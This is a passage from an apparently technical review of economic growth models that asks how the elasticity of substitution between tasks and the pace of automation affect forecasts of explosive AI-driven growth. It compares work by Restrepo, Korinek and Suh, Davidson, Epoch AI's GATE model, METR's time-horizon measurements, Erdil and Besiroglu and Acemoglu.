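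The six-year simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. This may not matter in software research, where people have no tasks left that could slow progress. But in hardware research and the rest of the economy, people still do 95% of the work. At a σ of 0.5, unlimited AI labour on the other 5% would raise output there by no more than 11%. An explosion in software therefore seems unlikely to spread to the whole economy in six years without much more automation elsewhere.

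Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model supports this in principle. With business-sector inputs, growth eventually explodes if x is above 1.25% a year at a σ of 0.5, or above 1.75% at 0.3. But if x is just above the threshold, the explosion could be centuries away, and Davidson and colleagues likewise expect that an economy close to their own threshold could take many decades to explode. For growth to explode within a few years at a σ well below 1, AI would have to take over most of the remaining tasks in that time.

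### When AI can do every essential task

Suppose AI can do every task, given enough computing power. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens in such an economy as computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Other work is supplementary. Hospitality and the arts might be examples, because an economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of them and without their price soaring. (In the CES formula, every task is a bottleneck by this definition at any finite σ.)

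Restrepo proves that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. If they did only part of it, that part would keep growing while the rest did not, and moving some computing power to the rest would raise output. Once computers do some of every bottleneck task, output becomes proportional to the total supply of computing power, counting each worker as the amount of computing that would replace them. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. This holds for almost any way of combining tasks, so σ affects the level of output and the path towards it, but not the long-run growth rate.

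If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than computing power. With the diminishing returns that Jones and Tonetti assume, output would grow a third faster, so computing power would have to rise by 22.5% a year for output growth to reach the forecasters' threshold of 30%. Restrepo still finds no explosion in the theorists' sense, because output's growth rate stays constant unless the growth of computing power accelerates.

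I think this last result depends mostly on his taking the growth of computing power as given. If a constant share of output paid for computing power instead, and AI also did the science, output would become infinite in finite time under the same equations, provided nothing else, such as energy or land, ran short.

The transition to full automation could be smooth or abrupt. Restrepo finds that if computing power is the limit, AI takes over tasks gradually, starting in each occupation with those that need the least computing. If algorithms are the limit, machines can take over a whole task as soon as someone works out how to automate it, and wages can jump up or down.

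*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds the possibility that AI might never be able to do some physical tasks, and sets σ to 1. If physical work has half the weight in production and only people can do it, each percentage point of growth in computing power adds half a percentage point to output growth, for as long as computing power keeps growing. With σ below 1, that contribution would shrink towards zero, and output would eventually grow only as fast as people get better at physical work.

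## How fast the automated share is assumed to rise

At a task elasticity (σ) of 0.5, growth is 2% a year if the automation rate (x) is 1%, and 30% if it is 15%. Nobody can yet measure the automation rate that advanced AI will bring, so forecasters derive it from assumptions about how tasks are spread from easy to hard for AI (the task-difficulty distribution) and how quickly AI moves up that scale.

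### From task difficulty to an automation rate

Let $h$ be the difficulty of the hardest task that AI can do, and $F(h)$ the share of tasks that are no harder. The automated share (β) is then $F(h)$. If $f(h)$ is the density of tasks along a logarithmic scale of difficulty, the automation rate is

$$x = \frac{f(h)}{1-F(h)}\cdot g_h$$

where $g_h$ is the growth rate of $h$. The fraction measures how many of the remaining tasks lie just beyond AI's reach, and $g_h$ measures how fast that reach extends.

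Suppose tasks are spread evenly along the logarithmic scale up to some hardest task, and AI improves at a steady rate. AI then takes over the same number of tasks each year while fewer remain, so x, the share of remaining tasks automated each year, is 1 divided by the number of years left until full automation. It is 5% when twenty years remain and 50% when two remain. Growth therefore rises sharply as full automation approaches, even if σ is well below 1.

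A Pareto distribution, by contrast, has no hardest task. Each doubling of AI's reach removes the same fraction of the remaining work, so x stays constant and growth stays steady. Aghion and colleagues simulated this case.

### One elasticity, three distributions

Early data may not be enough to tell which distribution of task difficulty is right. Three hypothetical economies each have a σ of 0.5, plentiful machines and displaced workers who all move to the remaining tasks, so growth is $x/(1-\sigma)$. In each economy, AI improves steadily and automates half of the remaining human tasks in the first twenty years, so the economies differ only in how difficulty is distributed across tasks.

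| Remaining tasks | AI does every task | Growth in year 20 | Growth passes 10% | Growth passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, up to a hardest task | year 40 | 10% | year 20 | year 33 |
| Thinning out towards a hardest task | year 68 | 8.3% | year 28 | year 55 |
| Pareto, with no hardest task | never | 6.9% | never | never |

(In the middle row, the remaining share is proportional to the square of the time left until full automation.)

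After twenty years, output is four times its initial level in all three economies, and their growth rates are still fairly close. Yet growth becomes explosive 13 years later in the first economy, 35 years later in the second and never in the third. Lowering σ to 0.3 delays explosive growth by only two years in the first economy and four in the second. All these dates assume that investment keeps up.

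### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) puts distributions like these into a growth model with saving and investment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh break work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in a job description, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's face, and rank the pieces by how much computation a machine needs for them. If the human brain has finite computing power, the ranking has an upper end. If society reserves some work for people, such as the jobs of priests and judges, AI may never take over all work.

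All four of their scenarios use a σ of 0.5 and start with 61% of tasks automated.

| Scenario | Distribution | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Pareto, with x at 1% a year | About 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded, full automation after 20 years | 18% a year in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded, full automation after 5 years | 18% a year, reached sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
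| Bout of automation | A mixture of bounded and Pareto | Fast at first, then limited by the long tail | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

The periods of 5 and 20 years come from a forecast that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023.

The distribution determines when growth takes off in this model, but not its eventual rate. Korinek and Suh assume that each year a unit of capital produces half a unit of output and a tenth of capital wears out. Combined with their assumptions about saving, these figures imply growth of 18% a year once machines can do everything, whatever the value of σ. Less productive machines would lower that rate.

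Wages collapse before full automation because labour stops being scarce. If capital is measured so that one unit does as much work as one person, workers earn more than machines only while the automated share of tasks is below $K/(K+L)$, which does not depend on σ. With the initial 4.6 units of capital per worker, this threshold is 82%. Above it, the remaining tasks cannot occupy everyone, so some people work alongside machines on automated tasks and earn what a machine earns. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, that is about 64% less than the initial wage.

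Saving adds capital and raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast investment proceeds relative to automation. With a Pareto distribution, wages grow fastest when x is 9% a year. Above that, automation outpaces investment and wage growth slows. Above 18%, wages collapse and then stagnate. If σ were 0.3, wages would grow fastest when x is 12.6%, but the 18% limit would not change.

Even in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25 if a fixed input, such as minerals, receives a 10% share of income. Output also eventually stops growing unless there is other technical progress.

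### Measuring difficulty by effective compute

To put dates on such scenarios, forecasters need a scale of difficulty that they can relate to real AI systems. They often use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Tom Davidson used this scale in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

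Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He called this difference the "FLOP gap". His best guess was that training takes $10^{32}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) for 20% of tasks and $10^{36}$ for all of them, or 10,000 times as many. He counted an AI system as able to do a task only if firms could profitably adopt it and make the necessary changes within a year.

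The evidence for the gap is indirect. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of human brain size and IQ suggest about two, though he admits that this extrapolation is highly speculative. The gap could exceed five orders of magnitude if the hardest tasks require training on problems that last a month, while easy tasks require problems that last only a few seconds. He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

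In a simple calculation where only human investment drives progress, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years, and a gap of two orders takes two or three. If AI also speeds up research and the economy, the larger gap takes about five years. When Davidson's Open Philanthropy report varies all the inputs together, the median is about three years, with a tenth of simulations below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

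*GATE*, Epoch AI's growth model, applies the same approach to all labour tasks. If $C$ is the effective compute behind the best AI system, $C_0$ the level at which further automation begins and $T$ the level needed for full automation, then between $C_0$ and $T$ the automated share is

$$\beta = 0.1 + 0.9\cdot\frac{\log C-\log C_0}{\log T-\log C_0}$$

By default, $T$ is $10^{36.5}$ operations, with a range from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$. The gap covers 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and $T$. At the default $T$, the gap is about six orders of magnitude wide, and each tenfold increase in effective compute within it automates another 15% of tasks. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2025, full automation would take about 11 years at the default $T$, 7 at the low end of the range and 15 at the high end. At roughly threefold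 growth a year, the pace in Davidson's simple calculation, these times would double.

Epoch AI took its default $T$ from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates, which compare AI training with the human brain and with evolution. It chose the width of the gap by assuming that substantial automation would begin after about a decade of further growth in computing, and it acknowledges that the evidence for this is weak. The straight line is also a simplification, and it matters for growth because it implies that x rises ever faster as full automation approaches. With a long tail of very hard tasks, x would not accelerate in this way.

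*GATE* also lets users make up for limited training by using more compute to run a system. Under the default settings, a system can do tasks that would normally need 316 times its training compute if users run it with 100,000 times as much compute. This brings up to 38% of all tasks within reach early, though doing them this way is very expensive.

### Converting time horizons into an automated share

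Training compute is an indirect measure of what AI can do at work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, already measures AI progress on this scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

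Tadepalli needs four assumptions to turn a horizon into an automated share:

- The time a task takes an expert captures how hard it is for AI.
- AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
- Each task counts in proportion to the hours that people spend on it.
- Above about four hours, task lengths follow a Pareto distribution.

The share of work left to people is then proportional to $h^{-k}$, where $h$ is the horizon and $k$ is the tail index, which is higher when long tasks are rarer. Tadepalli's central estimate of $k$ is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. That figure is about 30% at the low end of his range ($k = 0.52$) and 73% at the high end ($k = 1.87$).

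Combining these figures with the doubling time for horizons gives an automation rate. Tadepalli reports that horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days from 2023. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Horizon doubles every | Remaining work automated per year, k = 0.52 | k = 1.31 | k = 1.87 |
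|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 49% | 82% | 91% |
| 131 days | 63% | 92% | 97% |
| 3.6 months | 70% | 95% | 99% |

Tadepalli applies the conversion only to AI research, as part of a study of whether AI could set off an explosion in software progress. For comparison, Jones and Tonetti estimate x at 1.7% a year for the US business sector. If even the lowest figure in the table held across the economy, growth would be explosive at any σ, provided investment kept up.

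The tail index rests on little data. Tadepalli estimated it from 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing. Only 15 took more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. If he starts the tail at one hour, the same tasks give 0.52, the bottom of his range. The 1.87 comes from 246 coding jobs in a study where METR had asked developers for work that would take no more than two hours, so the sample was bound to include few long tasks.

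Tadepalli also checked GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and got an index of 1.34. He notes that this figure is not directly comparable, because it counts tasks and not hours. In a pure Pareto distribution, weighting by hours lowers the index by one, which would give 0.34 here. Each doubling of the time horizon would then automate only 21% of the remaining work, but at METR's latest pace that would still be about 54% of the remaining work a year. Uncertainty about the tail therefore matters less than whether the horizon trend applies to most work.

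### Do software tasks represent the economy?

Within software, the trend looks fairly solid. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical review of METR's 228 tasks, finds that human completion time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. Under a Pareto distribution, such an error would change the estimate of how much work AI can do today but not x.

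The assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon is harder to defend. Kinniment and colleagues find that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. With Tadepalli's central index and his sample of task lengths, a 27-hour horizon would leave people only 6% of the work in AI research. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI more easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so task length alone probably understates how hard the remaining work is.

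Evidence from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI themselves. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If benchmark and real-work horizons both doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmark but would not affect x. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean a lower x on real work than on the benchmark.

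Physical work is even further from METR's tasks. Davidson's FLOP gap covers only cognitive tasks, and *GATE* places manual and cognitive tasks on a single scale without examining whether robots lag behind software. Korinek and Suh argue that computation limits physical automation too, because a robot needs a lot of computation to walk over uneven ground. But physical automation also requires building the robots. None of these sources measures how quickly machines are taking over physical tasks.

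A simple calculation shows how a lag in automating physical work would affect growth. Suppose remote tasks start at Epoch AI's 34% of the total and AI takes over half of the remaining ones each year, while machines take over the remaining non-remote tasks at Jones and Tonetti's 1.7% a year. Across all tasks, x is 18% in the first year but only about 2.5% five years later, because few remote tasks are left. At a σ of 0.5, that would support a few years of very fast growth if investment kept up, followed by growth of 5% a year or less. This path resembles Korinek and Suh's bout of automation, and it seems more plausible for the next decade than one that applies either the software trend or the historical rate to all tasks.

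### When the elasticity affects what machines learn to do

So far, σ and x have been separate assumptions. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) shows how σ could influence which tasks machines take over. In its model, AI improves at a task by learning from data on that task, which the economy generates whenever it performs the task. Recordings of surgery, for example, help train a surgical robot but may do little for a financial model.

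If tasks are complements, the economy cannot neglect those that machines do badly. It keeps producing them, data on them accumulate, and machines catch up. If tasks are close substitutes, capital flows to the tasks where data are already plentiful, and machines may never learn the rest. Let η measure how strongly extra data raise machine productivity. When data on one task do not help with others, Farboodi and colleagues find that automation eventually becomes complete if

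$$\sigma \le \frac{1}{\eta}$$

and can remain partial if σ is higher. With diminishing returns to data (an η below 1), every σ below 1 leads to full automation in the long run.

In the earlier formulas, a lower σ reduces the growth that a given x produces, but here it also spreads automation to more tasks. A forecaster who varies σ while holding the path of automation fixed could therefore overstate how much bottlenecks slow growth in the long run. Farboodi and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect, so their result is not yet a reason to change any particular forecast.

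Full automation takes a long time in the model if the capital stock stays fixed. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, which is slower than under a constant x. If that share were inversely proportional to the years elapsed, for example, x would be about 10% in year 10 and 2% in year 50. People keep doing many tasks that machines could do because labour remains cheaper.

Once investment lets capital accumulate, however, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and data have steeply diminishing returns. Wages still stagnate in the long run, because workers generate the data that train the machines that replace them, and the gains from better machines eventually only offset the loss of work.

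Data from one task can also help machines perform another. If a chain of such spillovers connects all tasks, automation becomes complete in the long run for any values of σ and η. This may take a long time, however. When data circulate mainly within a core of data-rich sectors, machines can take over the core quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

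## Elasticities in models that forecast explosive growth

Models can forecast explosive growth with a task elasticity (σ) below 1. The best-known forecasts treat tasks as complements, mostly with a σ between 0.5 and 0.9. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which is within that range, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which is well below it. Forecasters of explosive growth therefore have to explain why the tasks left to people would not hold output back. Their explanations depend at least as much on how few those tasks are and how soon AI takes them over as on σ.

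### A boom before the bottleneck

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) accepted Aghion and colleagues' point that a single essential task AI can't do would eventually set the pace of growth. His reply does not depend on a particular value of σ.

First, he doubts that people would keep any essential task for long. Once machines match every human ability, including the ability to learn new work, nothing is left to automate. Firms can also reorganise their work to avoid needing tasks that machines can't do. The most likely exceptions are jobs where customers want a human being, such as carers, athletes and priests.

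In Aghion and colleagues' model, almost all spending would end up on work that hasn't been automated. Davidson finds this hard to believe, because countries competing for resources or military power would have to let the share of output they spend on automated work shrink towards zero. If they kept that share constant, the economy would behave as if σ were 1, and growth could explode if the share were large enough. But if automated work kept only 5% of spending and grew by 40% a year, it would add just two percentage points to growth.

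His other reply is that growth could be explosive for a while before the bottleneck slows it. Suppose human carers receive 5% of spending and their number never grows, while the supply of everything else rises by 40% a year. In the CES formula, if σ is 0.8, total output grows by more than 30% a year for twenty years and reaches nearly 400 times its initial level. If σ is 0.5, growth stays above 30% for five years and output reaches 4.4 times its initial level. If σ is 0.3, it does so for two years and output reaches 1.8 times its initial level. All three economies meet the usual definition of explosive growth, but only the first grows enough to be transformed.

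Growth can also keep accelerating even if AI never automates every task. Davidson's example is an economy that automates half of the remaining tasks in one year, two thirds of the rest in the next and three quarters of what is left in the third. He considers this path about as plausible as the constant automation rate that Aghion and colleagues favour, though he doesn't predict it. Sustained acceleration would also require machines to keep improving, since otherwise the speed at which the economy can build them would cap growth.

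Davidson still lists limits to automation among the objections he finds partly convincing. He thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that AI able to replace people in every job would cause explosive growth. In a review of his report, the economist Anton Korinek suggested that a virtual AI economy might grow at 30% a year while the human economy it trades with never does.

### How much work stays with people

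Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu quantified the bottleneck. They took their range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from estimates by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke of how easily the US economy replaces labour with capital. This capital–labour elasticity is not the same as σ, but it was the nearest measured quantity.

They applied the CES formula to consumers who value some services only when a person provides them. In the case they consider realistic, 5% to 10% of tasks are like this and σ is about 0.7. Their pessimistic case has 25% of tasks and a σ of one third. The table gives the resulting output as a multiple of its initial level when AI work is unlimited. Their own figures assume that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and the last column shows the result if those workers don't.

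| Tasks left to people | σ | Displaced workers all move | Displaced workers stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 22,000 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 2,200 | 215 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 102 | 25 |
| 10% | 1/3 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 8 | 2 |

With a σ of 0.7, explosive growth remains possible in every row, even if nobody finds new work. With a σ of one third, the outcome depends heavily on whether displaced workers find new work. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that even their pessimistic case raises output about tenfold, which could still be explosive if it happened in under a decade. The exact figure is eightfold, so the increase would have to happen in less than eight years for growth to average 30%. If displaced workers stayed idle, output would only double, which allows for less than three years of growth at 30% a year.

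Elsewhere in the same paper, they are less confident about this case. They write that if AI systems remained too unreliable to work without human supervision, people might keep 25% of tasks, and that with a σ near one third this could well prevent explosive growth. The two passages are compatible because the first depends on the gain arriving quickly.

Erdil and Besiroglu respond to the objection that automation might be too slow for explosive growth by arguing that the gains would arrive unevenly. If AI eventually does every task, a low σ holds growth back at first, then growth accelerates near the end as the last bottlenecks disappear.

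Suppose AI supplies a hundred times as much of each task it automates as people did, and displaced workers stay idle. With 90% of tasks automated, output is 28 times its initial level if σ is two thirds, but only 1.6 times if σ is one sixth. Full automation raises output a hundredfold in both cases. At the lower σ, automating the last 1% of tasks raises output fortyfold. Anyone who expects full automation can therefore assume a very low σ and still forecast explosive growth, though at a later date.

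σ also connects several objections that look independent. Regulation, unreliable AI and a taste for human service all leave some tasks with people, and they prevent explosive growth only if σ is low enough. It would be a mistake, as Erdil and Besiroglu note, to treat each as a separate chance of blocking it. If σ is high, all of these objections are weak, and if it is low, they all become stronger together. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can do most or all tasks, and consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. That floor would be hard to defend for someone who thinks σ is 0.3 and expects people to keep a quarter of tasks.

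### A fourfold limit on output

In Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, described in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the bottleneck is instead physical capital, which production still needs when AI automates cognitive work. If cognitive labour became unlimited while capital and technology stayed the same, GDP would rise only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion AI workers to a trillion might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

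In the model, unlimited cognitive labour can raise GDP to at most four times its starting level. By the cost-share formula, this limit implies an elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and capital of roughly 0.67 if labour receives half of all income, or 0.56 if it receives two thirds. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP by only 35% to 60%, depending on labour's share.

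Even a fourfold rise would be explosive if it took five years, with growth averaging 32% a year, but over a decade growth would average 15%. After this rise, growth in the model depends on building more capital and improving technology, and the capital stock takes many decades to start doubling every year. Davidson thinks this is far too slow. The model fixes the pace of general technical progress in advance, whereas he expects billions of AI systems to design robot factories that could copy themselves within a year. This judgement about robotics, which no value of σ can confirm or refute, leads him to expect faster GDP growth than his model produces.

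Bottlenecks also matter inside AI research. In a simplified version of the model with σ equal to 1, if effective compute doubles and human research effort grows by 25% each year, AI adds more to growth in software research than extra human researchers do once it performs about 25% of the tasks. If σ is 0.5 and AI does ten times as much work on each automated task as people do on each of the others, AI would have to perform 77% of the tasks to make the same contribution, ignoring the gains from automating more of them. Davidson expected bottlenecks to raise the 25% threshold "somewhat", which seems too mild if AI labour is plentiful.

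One of his comparisons gives a rough limit on how much this could delay AI progress. He ran several scenarios with and without the speed-up from AI automation, and measured how long AI took to go from being able to automate 20% of economic tasks to all of them.

| Scenario | With the speed-up | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium timeline, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years |
| Long timeline, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years |
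| Medium timeline, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| Medium timeline, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years |

A low σ in research could at worst cancel the speed-up, so in the central scenario it could lengthen the transition from 5 years to about 14. In the aggressive scenario σ hardly matters, because human investment alone is enough to complete the transition within a year.

### Growth in GATE

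Epoch AI's *GATE* is the most detailed of these models. Its default ρ of −0.65 corresponds to a σ of 0.61. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the default run can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them.

These results surprised them, and they tried to make the model less aggressive with three optional additions:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
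- Investors see an even chance that AI will never get past 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century, and it becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho also report that much lower values of ρ usually do not prevent a large acceleration, and they conclude that Baumol effects are weaker than they had expected.

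This conclusion can be checked with the formulas for growth under steady automation. If effective compute triples every year, AI in *GATE* takes over about 7% of all tasks annually, which is a rising share of the tasks that remain. If AI work on the automated tasks is plentiful and capital keeps pace with output, growth is $x/(1-\sigma)$ when displaced workers move to other tasks and $\sigma x/(1-\sigma)$ when they stay idle, where $x$ is the share of remaining tasks automated each year.

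| σ | Growth at 30% automated, workers move | Growth at 30% automated, workers idle | Automated share when growth passes 30%, workers move | Automated share when growth passes 30%, workers idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 26% | 16% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 52% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 4% | 66% | 90% |
| 0.17 | 12% | 2% | 71% | 95% |

(The top row runs somewhat ahead of *GATE*'s own results, since *GATE* also counts the cost of building up chips and other capital quickly.)

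If workers can move to the tasks AI hasn't automated, Potlogea and Ho's conclusion holds up well. Cutting σ from 0.61 to 0.17 roughly halves growth at any given automated share. This delays explosive growth by about four and a half years, the time AI needs to take over another third of all tasks. Growth can't fall much further, because even when σ is zero, the economy grows at the rate at which displaced workers increase the labour on the remaining tasks.

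If displaced workers stay idle, cutting σ from 0.61 to 0.3 reduces the growth given by the formula from 16% to 2% when 30% of tasks are automated, and from 18% to 5% when 40% are. Potlogea and Ho's version with all three additions also keeps displaced workers idle but leaves ρ at its default, so its 12% growth figure doesn't show the effect of combining strong bottlenecks with idle workers.

Growth eventually becomes explosive in every row because *GATE* assumes that AI keeps automating tasks at an even pace until none remain. This assumption contributes more to the result than the default σ does. If automation stopped at 80% of tasks, an economy with a σ of 0.3 and idle workers would never reach 30% growth, and its output would roughly double and then level off. With a σ of 0.61 and mobile workers, output could still rise about sixtyfold.

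*GATE* uses a single ρ for all labour tasks and a fixed list of tasks. According to its documentation, real tasks may complement each other in more complicated ways, and new ones may appear. The model also leaves out the choice between income and leisure, although people whose pay doubled every few years might well decide to work less. Potlogea and Ho add that it lacks explicit delays in adopting AI and in developing the robots needed for manual tasks. Other omissions, such as general productivity growth outside AI and rapid self-improvement in software on a fixed stock of chips, make its forecasts too cautious.

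### The missing 25 trillion dollars

In *GATE*'s default run, the world invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. The largest commitments Potlogea and Ho could point to, such as OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, were around $500 billion. Growth in the run reached 23% a year in 2027, which they themselves call extremely unlikely.

The model's sum is so large because workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and fully capable AI could capture much of that. A single planner who knows in advance how much automation each dollar will buy finds it worthwhile to spend enormous amounts to reach full automation sooner. Real investors don't know this and can't expect to keep all of the gains.

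Potlogea and Ho tested both explanations. Letting developers capture only part of the value of their research barely changed modeled investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go reduced it to about 15% of world output, or $16 trillion, which is still about thirty times the Stargate figure. They also mention fear of regulation or taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and conformism, but they can't identify a main cause.

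If *GATE* greatly overstates investment, this affects the forecast's dates, but it probably also means that *GATE* overstates growth at each automated share, so growth might not exceed 20% when AI reaches 30% of tasks. Investment determines how quickly AI moves from 30% to 40%, and growth depends on that speed. In the formula behind the table, if effective compute grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale, growth at 30% automated would be half as high in every row.

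Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they allow that investors may have noticed something the model lacks. They are also reluctant to keep adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable, since modellers who do that may be choosing their answer. This concern is fair, but a model that misses current investment by so much needs some correction before anyone relies on its growth rates. Potlogea and Ho claim only that its results are a reason not to be very confident on either side.

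### Returns to scale on a knife edge

A different line of criticism is that explosive growth comes from what these models assume about returns to scale, whatever the value of σ. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) makes this argument against both Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu. If AI can do all work, output depends only on inputs that investment can increase:

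$$Y = AK^{\alpha}$$

Here $K$ includes AI workers as well as machines. With $A$ constant, growth is steady if α is exactly 1. It fades if α is slightly lower, and output becomes infinite in finite time if α is slightly higher. The essay calls the forecasts "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics".

Davidson had already discussed knife edges and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. In most endogenous growth models, steady growth requires a parameter to have one exact value, while acceleration and stagnation each occur over a wide range. Theory therefore gives little reason to expect growth of 2% a year to continue indefinitely. He thinks the best explanation for the past century's steady growth is a growing population, and population growth is now slowing.

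Research also widens the range of α that leads to explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use a return to research of 0.32, so growth accelerates whenever α is above 0.68. The Foundation for American Innovation essay disputes the 0.32 and predicts that the return will fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. It also questions whether increasing returns in one firm or industry carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help make them.

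If the return to research fell to 0.1, α would have to be above 0.9 for growth to accelerate. With no return, α would have to be above 1, and the knife edge would be back. With α just below 1, growth would then eventually fade, but it could be explosive for years first. For example, if α is 0.95, technology never improves and capital starts out growing by 40% a year, output grows by 38% at first and still by 30% after capital has multiplied a hundredfold, which takes about 15 years. The 40% starting rate is a stronger assumption than the value of α, because it requires AI workers that are cheap relative to what they produce.

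The essay's argument about consumption is closer to the dispute over σ. Machines can already pour coffee, yet customers in rich cities pay baristas many times what similar workers earn in India. As people grow richer, they spend more on other people's time, and they have only 24 hours a day to enjoy anything. These are reasons to expect a low σ between human services and everything else. The essay doesn't estimate that elasticity or the share of tasks involved, so it doesn't directly contradict Erdil and Besiroglu's figures of 5% to 10% of tasks and a σ of 0.7.

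They point out that in most countries, giving everyone the living standards of the wealthiest residents would multiply GDP by orders of magnitude. That suggests people still have many unmet wants. But the wealthy also employ cooks, nannies and drivers, and everyone could have those services only if AI did the work and people were happy to let it.

The two sides also use different standards for explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation essay accepts that AI could bring a dramatic but temporary acceleration, and doubts only that growth could stay at 30% a year. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, a single year above 30% counts as explosive growth.

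## Elasticities in models that forecast slow growth

The two best-known forecasts of slow growth use the task elasticity (σ) very differently. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate would be almost the same with σ at 0 or at 2. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and base their argument on it, though in their simulations how fast machines improve makes more difference than σ does.

### An estimate that barely uses σ

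Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the four numbers he multiplies to get this estimate. Tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP, firms can profitably automate 23% of those, AI cuts labour costs on them by 27%, and labour accounts for 53.5% of their value.

The method relies on Hulten's theorem (1978), under which a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's cost share. σ determines how the cost share changes as the improvement grows, but a small improvement barely changes it.

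Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu in the same year. They kept his formula but disputed his inputs. They used 60% for the share of GDP exposed to AI and 50%, 40% and 57% for the other inputs, which gave growth of 6.8% over the decade. The difference in the exposed share accounts for nearly half of the tenfold gap between the two forecasts, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The next table puts both sets of inputs through the full CES formula, assuming that the freed workers and machines move to other tasks.

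| | Acemoglu's inputs | Aghion and Bunel's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple multiplication | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| σ = 0 | 0.67% | 7.3% |
| σ = 0.3 | 0.68% | 7.6% |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.69% | 7.7% |
| σ = 1 | 0.72% | 8.1% |
| σ = 2 | 0.78% | 8.9% |

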